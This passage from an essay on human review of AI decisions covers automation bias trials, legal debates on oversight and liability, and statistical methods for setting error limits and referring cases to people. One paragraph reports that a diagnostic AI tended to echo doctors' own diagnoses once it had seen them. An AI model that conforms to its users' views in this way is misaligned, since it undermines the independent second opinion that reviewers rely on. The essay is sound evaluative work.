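A reviewer can check a legal requirement or a scan finding against a document, so errors such as an invented finding are probably much easier to catch than a poor judgement about which of two plausible diagnoses is right. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), a doctor caught another checkable error, an AI recommendation to start thyroid hormone before a test had confirmed that the patient needed it.

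Even a person much less accurate than the AI can help if they have two answers to choose from. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered quiz questions in teams with AI systems. Alone, the people got just over a third right, and the best AI on each team got about three quarters. The teams got 81.7% right, although the people gave an answer that neither AI had given only 7.7% of the time. They contributed mostly by recognising good answers. Most review arrangements don't use this skill, because they show the reviewer one answer and ask for a yes or no.

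### Remedies that researchers have tested

Having doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer should stop it from influencing theirs. Everett's trial randomly assigned doctors to answer before or after seeing the AI's answer. Those who answered first scored 82% overall and the others 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher.

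The trial also found an unexpected problem when doctors went first. The AI received their answers before giving its own, and its answers tended to agree with theirs. In a sample of cases, all three of the doctor's first diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An organisation that wants two independent opinions should record both before sharing either.

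The trial had no planted errors, so it doesn't show whether going first makes doctors better at rejecting wrong advice. Going first doesn't fully protect them, though. The dermatologists in Chanda's trial all went first, and they still gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were initially right and CORA was wrong.

An experiment by Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations didn't solve the problem, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). Written explanations have had mixed results. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists were given 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, while the rest saw GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses,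 or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points compared with no AI, while the diagnosis alone and the list made no clear difference.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing an AI's step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find its errors, but their figures on wrong diagnoses don't support this very well. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 25% to 31% of the time with hardly any explanation, and 63% to 80% of the time with a list of diagnoses. The model was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. Reasoning still had an advantage after adjustment for this difference.

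Cited sources can make a wrong answer more convincing. Chanda and colleagues looked at cases where the doctor had been right and CORA wrong. Doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small and the sources were not assigned at random, but a passage about the right disease can easily look like proof of the wrong conclusion.

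All the doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically, but the planted errors still lowered their scores considerably. Training may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

**Showing uncertainty.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 trained doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six suggestions. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three other language models with a red, amber or green light. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors, though the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

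This is the most promising of these remedies, because it showed doctors which suggestions to doubt. But it depends on the other models detecting the error, and they may detect an error planted by a researcher more easily than one they would have made themselves.

The rating models already did part of the reviewer's job. Wu and colleagues tested having AI do the whole job, with one model revising another's treatment plan. This reduced potential harm if the final reviewer was a strong model, and combining models from different companies worked better than having a model check itself.

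### Should agencies have to prove that review works?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that rules requiring review are worse than useless if people can't follow them. Green writes, as quoted by Wilson and colleagues, that these policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". For example, an agency would struggle to defend software that wrongly refuses one benefit claim in ten. But if a clerk signs each refusal, the agency can buy the software, say that it only advises, and blame the clerk for the mistakes.

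Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then examine and approve the justification. While the EU was negotiating the AI Act, the German economic research institute ZEW (2023) similarly recommended testing human oversight and not relying on it if it fails to prevent harm or makes things worse.

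Supporting mandatory tests is compatible with thinking that oversight sometimes works. An article in The Parliament Magazine that also calls for such tests describes British child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's bad advice. By contrast, it says, people in an experiment never learned to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

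One objection to Green is that bad review can still be better than none. In Michigan, the fraud accusations that a person had reviewed were wrong about half as often as the fully automated ones. The two sets of cases may have differed, but review should also help when a system is this bad, because almost any override is an improvement. Green could answer that nobody should have used such a system, which is right but doesn't help people whose agency already has one. For them, a review requirement is a reasonable stopgap while the agency gathers evidence.

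Testing also costs money, and the results go out of date. A test of last year's model with experienced clerks is weak evidence of how new clerks will do with this year's model. A large agency can afford to repeat the test, but a rural health department probably can't. The department could rely on tests from similar offices, or use AI only where a mistake is easy to reverse.

### Who takes the blame

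M.C. Elish warns that the reviewer becomes a "moral crumple zone". Because the reviewer is the last person to handle the case and their name is on the decision, the blame can fall on them instead of on the company that built the system or the managers who set the quota. This objection would apply even if review reduced errors.

Liu and Wu observe in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* that current arrangements often put most of the liability on the individual clinician. A defender of these arrangements could say that people check more carefully when they have to answer for the result.

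One experiment gave 96 doctors diagnostic advice from GPT-5.2 and varied how responsibility was presented to them. Doctors who were told they were fully responsible got 59.6% of diagnoses right, nearly the same as the control group's 59.2%. Those told they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers got 49.6%, though this drop could be chance. Doctors who were presented with the question of responsibility when they and the AI disagreed did best, at 71.7%.

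Each group had only 24 doctors, and no one faced a real lawsuit. Still, the result suggests that making reviewers liable for everything doesn't improve accuracy much, while drawing their attention to the right cases might.

A law can still hold the organisation liable for a wrongful refusal, whether or not a clerk signed it. This would give the organisation a reason to hire enough reviewers or to stop using a bad system, which are decisions the clerk can't make. It would also give injured patients someone to sue who can pay.

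### The right to a human decision

Crootof, Kaminski and Price think lawmakers too often add a person to a process hoping to get the best of both human and machine. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They want lawmakers to decide what the person is for, then regulate the whole arrangement so that the person can do it. For example, a reviewer who is there to slow down a hasty process needs the power to delay a decision, and one who is there to treat applicants with respect needs to talk to them. Either reviewer could do their job perfectly and still fail an accuracy test.

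In one version of the dignity argument, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgement in the same way themselves. A judge who sends someone to prison could one day be a defendant, unlike a machine. Someone who holds this view could accept a human judge who makes more errors than a machine, much as many people would want a jury even if a panel of experts made fewer mistakes.

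Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) argues against such a right, because human decisions are often biased and the real reasons for them can be as hard to discover as an algorithm's. Huq suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might protect people better. In practice, a right to a human decision can also lead to review in name only, which does nothing for anyone's dignity.

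A hearing avoids some of this conflict because it can also improve accuracy. An applicant may explain that the income on file belongs to a relative with the same name, which neither the software nor a clerk reading the file could have known. Reviewers are most likely to improve on the AI's decision when they have evidence like this that it lacked. But few people ask for a hearing, so it matters a great deal whether the refusal letter makes appealing easy.

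### Where the AI alone is more accurate

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA that having doctors correct an AI's errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance" once the AI is consistently better than doctors. They attribute this to experts' distrust of algorithms and the loss of skill among doctors who rely on AI. Medical Economics reports that they expect AI to be ready to do some clinical tasks without doctors by 2030. Two of the four have a financial interest. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The American Medical Association, whose members also have an interest in the question, maintains that AI should assist doctors.

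The trials support the claim only for written cases with known answers, where a doctor usually doesn't improve on a good model and sometimes makes its results worse. These cases give the doctor and the AI the same facts, which removes the doctor's main advantage. In a clinic, the doctor may notice that a patient looks far sicker than the record suggests. But a doctor in a clinic also has more interruptions and less time than a volunteer in a trial.

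There is little evidence from live care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. This is some evidence against automation bias, but it doesn't show whether the doctors or the chatbot were more accurate.

If the AI turns out to be more accurate on live cases, requiring review of every case will lead to more wrong decisions. The reviewer in the opening example would add 158 errors per 10,000 cases when the AI's error rate is 1%. Lawmakers might accept the extra errors for prison sentences and not for eye tests, but they should know roughly how many to expect. They can reduce the number by requiring review only when a patient asks for it, the AI is unsure, or a person has information the AI lacks.

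Another accuracy argument for keeping the reviewer is that the AI may get worse. Suppose a faulty update raises its error rate from 1% to 20%. The same reviewer would then remove 640 errors per 10,000 cases, so one bad month would make up for four ordinary ones. This assumes that the reviewer still catches 40% of errors after months of seeing almost none, which is optimistic given that ten correct suggestions were enough to lead Dratsch's radiologists to trust wrong ones. Rechecking a random 50 cases after each update would take far less work. At a 20% error rate, that sample would contain about ten errors instead of the usual one or none.

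Removing reviewers should require evidence, just as relying on them should. A hospital could have one group of doctors diagnose real cases without seeing the AI's answers and a second group diagnose them with the answers, then compare both groups and the AI against the patients' later confirmed diagnoses. It should also compare results separately for children, patients with rare diseases and other groups that the AI may have seen little of in training, because an AI that is better on average can still be worse for them.

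## How acceptable error limits are chosen

After a hospital measures how often its AI is wrong, it still has to decide what error rate is acceptable. It can set a fixed target, compare the system with current practice, measure how often reviewers agree with it, or limit the total harm its errors cause. The same system can pass under one method and fail under another. All of these methods require enough cases, and showing that a system makes fewer than one serious error in 1,000 takes more cases than most people expect.

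### A fixed performance goal

A regulator or buyer picks a minimum score, such as 90% sensitivity, and the system has to reach it in a test. A test includes only some of the patients the system will ever see, so a careful rule uses the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true rates that fit the results. The system passes if

$$\text{lower end of the interval} \ge \text{goal}$$

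Suppose a rule requires the whole 95% confidence interval for a program's sensitivity to be above 90%. A program that finds 92 of 100 ill patients fails, because its interval runs from about 85% to 96%. A program that finds 920 of 1,000 also has a sensitivity of 92%, but it passes because its interval runs from 90.2% to 93.5%. If the rule only required "90% sensitivity", both companies could claim to have met it.

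Some screening programmes use goals of this kind, which are easy to publish and check. But the method provides no basis for choosing 90% over 95%. A company can also pass more easily by testing mostly patients with advanced disease, which is easier to spot than early disease, so the rule has to specify the mix of patients.

### No worse than current practice

Comparing an AI system with the people who do the job now gives a reason for choosing a particular error limit. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US standards agency, says that AI meant to support or replace human decisions needs some baseline for comparison. It adds that this is hard to do systematically because AI systems perform tasks differently from people.

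The new method usually doesn't have to match the old one exactly. The organisation chooses a non-inferiority margin, $m$, before the trial, and the system passes if

$$\text{lower end of the interval for (new rate} - \text{current rate)} > -m$$

Suppose human graders find 90% of serious cases, and the software may fall short of them by a margin of up to five percentage points. In a trial, the software finds one point fewer than the graders, with a confidence interval from four points fewer to two points more. It passes because the whole interval is within the margin. If the interval ran from seven points fewer to five points more, the software would fail with the same estimate, because the trial wouldn't have ruled out a seven-point shortfall.

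A narrow margin makes for an expensive trial. If humans and software read different patients' pictures and both find a share $p$ of the ill, the number of ill patients needed in each group is about

$$n = \frac{15.7 \times p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

for an 80% chance of passing. With $p$ at 90%, a five-point margin takes about 565 ill patients per group and a two-point margin about 3,500. If one person in 100 is ill, even the wider margin means screening more than 56,000 people per group. Having both read the same pictures reduces the number, but companies still have a good reason to argue for a wide margin.

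Small losses can also add up. If each new system's sensitivity is three percentage points lower than its predecessor's, and each passes when compared with that predecessor, sensitivity falls from 90% to 81% after three replacements. Comparing every system with the original standard prevents this. A worse problem is that current practice may be terrible. Software could be "non-inferior" to Michigan's human-reviewed fraud accusations, nearly half of which were wrong, and still ruin thousands of people.

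### Agreement with reviewers

Sometimes nobody can quickly establish the right answer. For example, when an AI decides whether to renew a patient's prescription, the best available check may be whether a doctor would have made the same decision, so the organisation sets a minimum rate at which the AI must agree with doctors.

Doctors disagree with each other too, and this limits how high the rate can go. Suppose two doctors decide the same cases separately and agree on 82% of them. In the other 18%, the AI can match at most one of the two. If $H$ is the share of cases on which the doctors agree, then

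$$\text{AI's average agreement with the two doctors} \le \frac{1+H}{2}$$

which here is 91%. No AI could meet a 95% limit, even if it was always right. Limits of 98% and 99%, like those in Utah's prescription pilots, would be attainable only if doctors working independently agreed with each other on at least 96% and 98% of cases.

A doctor who sees the AI's answer first may agree with it far more often than this, but some of that agreement will come from automation bias. An organisation should therefore measure $H$ before setting the limit, using doctors who decide without seeing the AI's answer.

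High agreement can also come from easy cases. If doctors approve 95% of requests, a program that approves everything agrees with them 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side approves. For the program that approves everything, both are 95%, so kappa is zero.

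Neither figure measures how serious the disagreements are. Two systems can each agree with doctors 98% of the time, but in the remaining cases one disagrees about whether to supply 60 or 90 tablets, while the other renews drugs that could kill the patient.

### A limit on expected harm

The last method weights each type of error by how bad it is. For a screening test,

$$\text{expected harm} = w \times \text{missed cases} + \text{false alarms}$$

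where $w$ is the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one missed case. The table applies three weights to the three referral thresholds from the earlier screening example.

| Referral threshold | Missed cases | False alarms | Harm if w = 50 | Harm if w = 100 | Harm if w = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 5 | 1,980 | 2,230 | 2,480 | **3,480** |
| Middle | 10 | 990 | 1,490 | **1,990** | 3,990 |
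| Higher | 20 | 297 | **1,297** | 2,297 | 6,297 |

The least harmful threshold depends on $w$, the number of false alarms considered as bad as one missed case. The highest threshold does the least harm if $w$ is below about 69, the lowest if $w$ is above 198, and the middle one if $w$ is in between. A hospital that has picked any of them has implicitly chosen a range for $w$, whether or not anyone discussed it.

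The hospital can then set a limit on the total, such as the harm its human graders cause now. This is the only one of the methods that puts a number on the harm an error does, but the weights are value judgements that people will disagree about. A total also allows trade-offs that few would accept. With $w$ at 100, a limit of 2,000 allows 20 missed cases with no false alarms, or 2,000 false alarms with no missed cases. A separate cap on the most serious errors rules out the worst of these trade-offs.

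### What "acceptable" means in law

The EU AI Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce its risks until the remaining, or residual, risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The article doesn't specify who makes this judgment.

It does require providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand. This stops a provider from running the test and then choosing a limit that the system meets. A provider could still choose an easy limit in advance, although the thresholds have to be appropriate to the system's purpose.

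Much of this language comes from medical devices. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing their risks, treats risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A manufacturer sets criteria for acceptable risk, lists the hazards, estimates the risk of each, compares it with the criteria, adds safeguards, and evaluates the remaining risk. For eye-screening software, one hazard would be an all-clear for a patient with active new blood vessels. A possible safeguard is to send every blurred picture to a person for review.

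British safety law requires organisations to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Britain's Health and Safety Executive normally won't tolerate a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public. It rarely asks for further precautions when the risk is below 1 in a million.

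The European Commission wanted a stricter limit for medical devices than "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes how the Commission objected in 2010 that the standard ISO 14971 treated the EU requirement to reduce risks "as far as possible" as if it meant ALARP. The European edition of the standard then ruled out economic considerations. The organisations that certify devices reported that manufacturers no longer knew when to stop adding safeguards, since they could nearly always add another. Some consultants told their clients to do the cost calculation anyway and keep it in a separate document.

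The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act reused "as far as possible" but left out the definition from the medical device rules, under which a manufacturer needn't reduce a risk if doing so would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. ISO's guidance gives the example of an electrosurgical tool, which would be safer at low power but wouldn't work. Similarly, eye-screening software that sent every picture to a person would never give a mistaken all-clear but would be useless.

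Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which referred to risks "reasonably judged to be acceptable". They argue that a reasonableness standard makes companies state their trade-offs openly, while an impossible standard encourages companies to fudge them.

The final Act is a compromise. It requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", a phrase from Parliament's version. Following the Council of the EU, it limits this duty to risks that providers can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. It also drops the word "reasonably" before "judged". A provider who rejects a safeguard because of its price could cite the Act's references to "appropriate" measures and balance, while a regulator could answer that the safeguard was technically feasible, and courts will probably have to settle the dispute.

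### The negligence formula

American courts sometimes put the same question as a sum. Under a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution when

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm it would prevent and $L$ the size of the loss.

Suppose a second check of each AI all-clear costs $5 and prevents one serious miss in 2,000 cases, with an average loss of $40,000 per miss. Then $P \times L$ is $20, which exceeds the $5 cost, so a hospital that skips the check is negligent under the formula. If a better model means that the check prevents only one miss in 20,000 cases, $P \times L$ is $2 and the hospital may drop the check. The formula therefore sets the limit at the break-even point, $B/L$, or one prevented miss in 8,000 cases.

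ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") is more demanding than a break-even test. A British employer might have to keep a check that costs $5 and prevents $2 of expected harm, because the cost may not be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under the Commission's old reading of "as far as possible", the cost wouldn't matter.

Courts aren't given these numbers in real cases. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that AI makes the terms of the formula especially hard to set. If a hospital buys a program because it finds tumours no doctor can see, the burden of having a doctor verify its answers is close to infinite, so the formula would never require it. The probability is unknown until someone collects data on failures. Courts may then infer from the accident itself that the precautions were inadequate.

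Htin would tie the burden to the cost of following a recognised standard, and have courts treat compliance as initial evidence of reasonable care. Texas already protects developers who follow NIST's framework. But NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because acceptable risk depends on the use. It says organisations without other guidelines should define a reasonable tolerance themselves. A company could therefore follow the framework, choose a lenient limit, and cite the framework in its defence. The main exception is that NIST wants deployment to stop while severe harms are occurring or significant ones are imminent.

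NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). According to the framework's page, the White House told NIST in a July 2025 plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those changes wouldn't give companies a numerical error limit either.

### The European standard and who decides

CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard, *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026), leaves the gap in Article 9 open. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO 14971 takes the same approach. The company selling the system therefore chooses the number, because neither the Act nor the draft standard sets one.

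The draft dates from May 2026, and its German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was open for public comment until 11 November. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard for the AI Act, on quality management. The other standards were still in development as of October 2026, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which was updated that month.

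To save time, the standards bodies have allowed themselves to skip the final vote if the consultation result is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments would then be held for the next version. If the bodies skip the vote on the risk standard, it could be published without an answer to a patient group that objected in November.

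Under the draft, the provider decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and its management is responsible for the policy behind the criteria. This makes some sense because the provider knows the system best and has to answer for it. But the provider also earns money from each sale, while a patient who gets a false all-clear bears the harm. Parliament wanted providers to involve experts and outside stakeholders "when relevant" in reducing risks, but the final Article 9 doesn't require this.

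The people affected have little influence over the standards either. Euronews (2025) reported that 55% of the 143 members of the European committee on AI standards represented companies or consultancies, and 9% civil society. A campaign group complained about the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. Her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (25 November 2026), found no maladministration. She noted that the Commission reviews the standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more, but she urged it to press for more openness.

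Patients can say how many unnecessary hospital visits they would accept to avoid one missed case, which is the weight $w$ in the harm formula. They are better placed to answer that than the company is, even though most of them probably can't choose between an error rate of 0.1% and one of 0.2%. Most executives would struggle with that choice too. Asking a few hundred patients would cost little compared with a trial.

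Whoever sets the limit should also be able to change it. Baum and Laux count setting limits in advance as human oversight only if the person who sets them can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits. Otherwise, they treat it as part of the system's design.

### Limits for each group

A limit on the average can hide a bad result for a minority. Suppose a clinic sets a maximum error rate of 2%:

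| Group | Patients | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 90 | 1% |
| B | 1,000 | 80 | 8% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 170 | 1.7% |

The clinic is within its limit overall, although the rate in group B is four times the limit. Applying the limit to each group separately would show this.

The best-known numerical test for groups compares outcomes instead of errors. US federal guidelines from 1978 introduced the four-fifths rule for hiring:

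$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{group's selection rate}}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}$$

If an employer hires 60% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 0.75. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, so the employer may have to justify its hiring method. The threshold was never a strict pass mark, because a smaller gap can still be evidence of discrimination and a larger one may be due to chance in a small sample. In April 2025 a presidential order told federal agencies to give adverse impact cases low priority, but the ratio is still widely used.

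New York City made impact ratios the centre of a law on automated hiring tools, which it has enforced since July 2023. An employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish the impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it might be sued for discrimination under other laws. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, and the auditor may leave out any category with less than 2% of applicants.

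Colorado's insurance regulator proposed something closer to a limit in a draft rule of September 2023. Life insurers would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare results for Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with those for white applicants. If a gap was statistically significant and was at least five percentage points in approvals or 5% in price, the insurer would have to find out which data caused it. Requiring both significance and a minimum size is sensible, because an insurer with very many applicants will find statistically significant gaps that are too small to matter.

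Both tests can miss a large difference when most applicants are approved. Suppose an insurer approves 98% of white applicants and 94% of Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.96 and the gap is four points, so the insurer passes both tests. But it refuses Black applicants at three times the rate of white applicants, 6% compared with 2%. Comparing refusal rates makes more sense for adverse decisions.

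Neither test shows whether the refusals were right, so an organisation also needs error rates for each group. It can't always make all of these rates equal across groups. If a disease is much more common in one group than in another, a system can have the same sensitivity in both, meaning it flags the same share of ill people, while the share of flagged people who are actually ill differs widely. Someone has to choose which rate the limit applies to. For a disease that is dangerous to miss, sensitivity is usually the better choice.

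### How many cases a limit needs

A system that has handled 250 cases without a serious error may still have a true error rate above zero, because a system with a low rate will often get through 250 cases by luck.

If the true rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

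Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$, which is almost exactly −3. For small rates, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. After 250 cases without a serious error, the true rate could still be 1.2%. After 1,250 cases, it could be 0.24%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000 cases, and a single error among them raises the bound well above that:

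| Serious errors found | Bound after 250 cases | After 1,250 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 0.24% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 0.38% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.50% | 0.21% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 0.62% | 0.26% |

These are one-sided bounds, which allow a 5% chance of being wrong in one direction. A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% on each side, which raises the 3 to about 3.7. The earlier figure of 86% for 25 out of 25 cases comes from a two-sided interval.

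A system that meets the limit can easily fail a test that allows no errors. If the limit is 0.1% and the system's true error rate is 0.05%, it has only about a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. A system with a true rate of 0.01% would pass about three times in four. To be likely to pass, a company needs a system with an error rate far below the limit, or a much larger test that allows a few errors.

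The rule also assumes that someone notices every error. If reviewers catch only a share $c$ of serious errors, the bound becomes $3/(cn)$. With a catch rate of 40%, as in the earlier example, 250 cases with no *detected* errors show only that the rate is probably below 3%. Repeat requests from the same patients add less evidence than requests from new patients, because the system may make the same mistake each time. An update that changes how the system decides can make the old count irrelevant.

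Checking a separate error limit for each group requires many more cases. Showing that a group's error rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 error-free cases from that group. If the group makes up 5% of patients, the organisation will have to wait for about 60,000 cases in total. For small groups, it will have to either deliberately collect extra cases or accept a looser limit and disclose that it has done so.

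### Confidence intervals for agreement rates

Agreement rates are rarely exactly 100%, so they need a different formula. The textbook interval for an observed rate $\hat{p}$ is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

It works badly near 100%. If a doctor agrees with the AI in all 250 cases, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if no doubt remained. The Wilson interval behaves better:

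$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

| Cases where the doctor agreed | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 245 of 250 | 98.0% | 95.4% to 99.1% |
| 249 of 250 | 99.6% | 97.8% to 99.9% |
| 250 of 250 | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |
| 1,225 of 1,250 | 98.0% | 97.1% to 98.6% |
| 1,238 of 1,250 | 99.0% | 98.3% to 99.4% |

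A limit of "98% agreement" can mean very different things. If the observed rate has to reach 98%, 245 agreements in 250 cases are enough. If the company has to show that the true rate is at least 98%, it needs all 250. If the system can stay in use until someone shows that its true rate is below 98%, 241 could be enough.

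## How individual cases are sent to a person

An organisation that has set a limit on errors still has to decide which individual cases a person will review. Some cases go to a person under a fixed rule, and others because the system's answer seems uncertain.

### Hard stops

Hard stops, such as Scotland's rule for ungradable eye photographs, send a case to a person however confident the system is. Other typical triggers are a symptom such as chest pain, a missing record, or a request from the person concerned to deal with a human. Utah's prescription pilots use a list of such triggers.

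A hard stop can also test whether the AI's output makes sense. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives an invented example in which a program reads a bank statement and records a payroll payment of 480,000 as money coming in. The program reads nearly every character correctly, but the balances no longer add up. A simple arithmetic check catches the error and blocks the entry until a person reviews it.

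Hard stops, which always send certain kinds of output to a person, are easy to explain and audit, and they can work as well as referring the cases where the AI is least confident. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* tested software that outlines liver tumours on scans and sometimes returns an empty outline. Setting aside the 22 empty outlines raised the average score for the rest from 0.366 to 0.450, where 1 is a perfect outline. Referral by confidence did no better until it had removed more than about 20% of all cases. Beyond that point it did better because the fixed rule had no more cases to refer, and the average reached 0.516 with 30% removed. *READY or Not* (2026) found that always referring an AI's "indeterminate" verdicts sent 48.9% of cases to a person on average, slightly fewer than the 53.0% sent by confidence.

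A hard stop only works for conditions that somebody thought of in advance. A rule triggered by the words "chest pain" will miss a patient who writes that an elephant is sitting on their chest.

### Chow's rule

For cases that no hard stop catches, the usual approach is to refer those the AI is most likely to get wrong. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out how likely an error has to be before referral is worthwhile. Let $p$ be the chance that the AI is wrong about a case, $L$ the cost of an error and $c$ the cost of a review. If the AI decides, the expected cost is $p \times L$. If a reviewer who is always right decides, the cost is $c$. Review is therefore cheaper when

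$$p > \frac{c}{L}$$

If a review costs 20 and an error costs 1,000, the organisation should refer cases with more than a 2% chance of error.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they get a share $r$ of the referred cases wrong, a review costs $c + rL$ on average, and the rule that Lonkar derives becomes

$$p > r + \frac{c}{L}$$

When reviewers are wrong in 3% of such cases, the threshold for sending a case to a person rises from 2% to 5%. A case with a 4% chance of error should stay with the AI, because the review would cost more than the small improvement is worth.

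In this version, raising the cost of an error from 1,000 to 100,000 only lowers the threshold from 5% to 3.02%, because the threshold can't go below the reviewer's own error rate. When errors are very expensive, making reviewers more accurate therefore helps more than making reviews cheaper.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the AI has to put each case on the correct side of the threshold but doesn't need to estimate $p$ exactly.

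### Risk and coverage

An organisation that can't agree on how heavily to weigh an error can instead compare the coverage and risk that each threshold would produce. Coverage is the share of cases the AI decides alone, and risk is its error rate on those cases. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. If the AI's more confident decisions are more often correct, risk falls as the AI decides fewer cases alone.

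*Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images* gives three points on such a curve. The last two columns convert them into errors per 1,000 patients.

| Cases referred | Accuracy on the rest | AI errors left | Errors removed by the last 100 referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 103 | – |
| 10% | 93.2% | 61 | 42 |
| 20% | 95.1% | 39 | 22 |

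The first 100 referrals remove 42 errors from the cases left to the AI, and the next 100 remove only 22. Later referrals usually remove fewer errors because the cases with the lowest AI confidence are referred first.

A curve that plots only accuracy can hide missed disease. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, software that kept only its most confident 25% of images from the digestive tract raised its accuracy from 68.3% to 85.2%, but it still missed 39% of the abnormal images among those it kept. Most of the improvement came from recognising normal images, so a hospital should plot missed disease separately.

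The curve also doesn't show what happens to the referred cases. *Conversational AI for Child Abuse Detection Through Multistage Counseling* reports that a language model reached 100% accuracy by sending 53.58% of cases to a counsellor, assuming the counsellor is always right. If counsellors were right 90% of the time, about 5% of all cases would end in a wrong answer.

### Checking the AI's confidence

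Chow's rule requires the real chance of error, but software can only estimate it. The estimates are calibrated if they match how often the AI is actually wrong. For example, a calibrated AI is right in 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence.

Suppose the AI estimates a 1% chance of error for each of 1,000 cases, but the true figure is 6%. Under the 5% threshold, the AI decides them all and makes 60 errors, which cost 60,000. Human review would have cost 50,000, with 20,000 for the reviews and 30,000 for the reviewers' 30 errors. The rule leads to the more expensive option because the AI is overconfident.

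To check calibration, developers take cases with known answers, group them by stated confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with the share the AI got right. A plot of the results is called a reliability diagram. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

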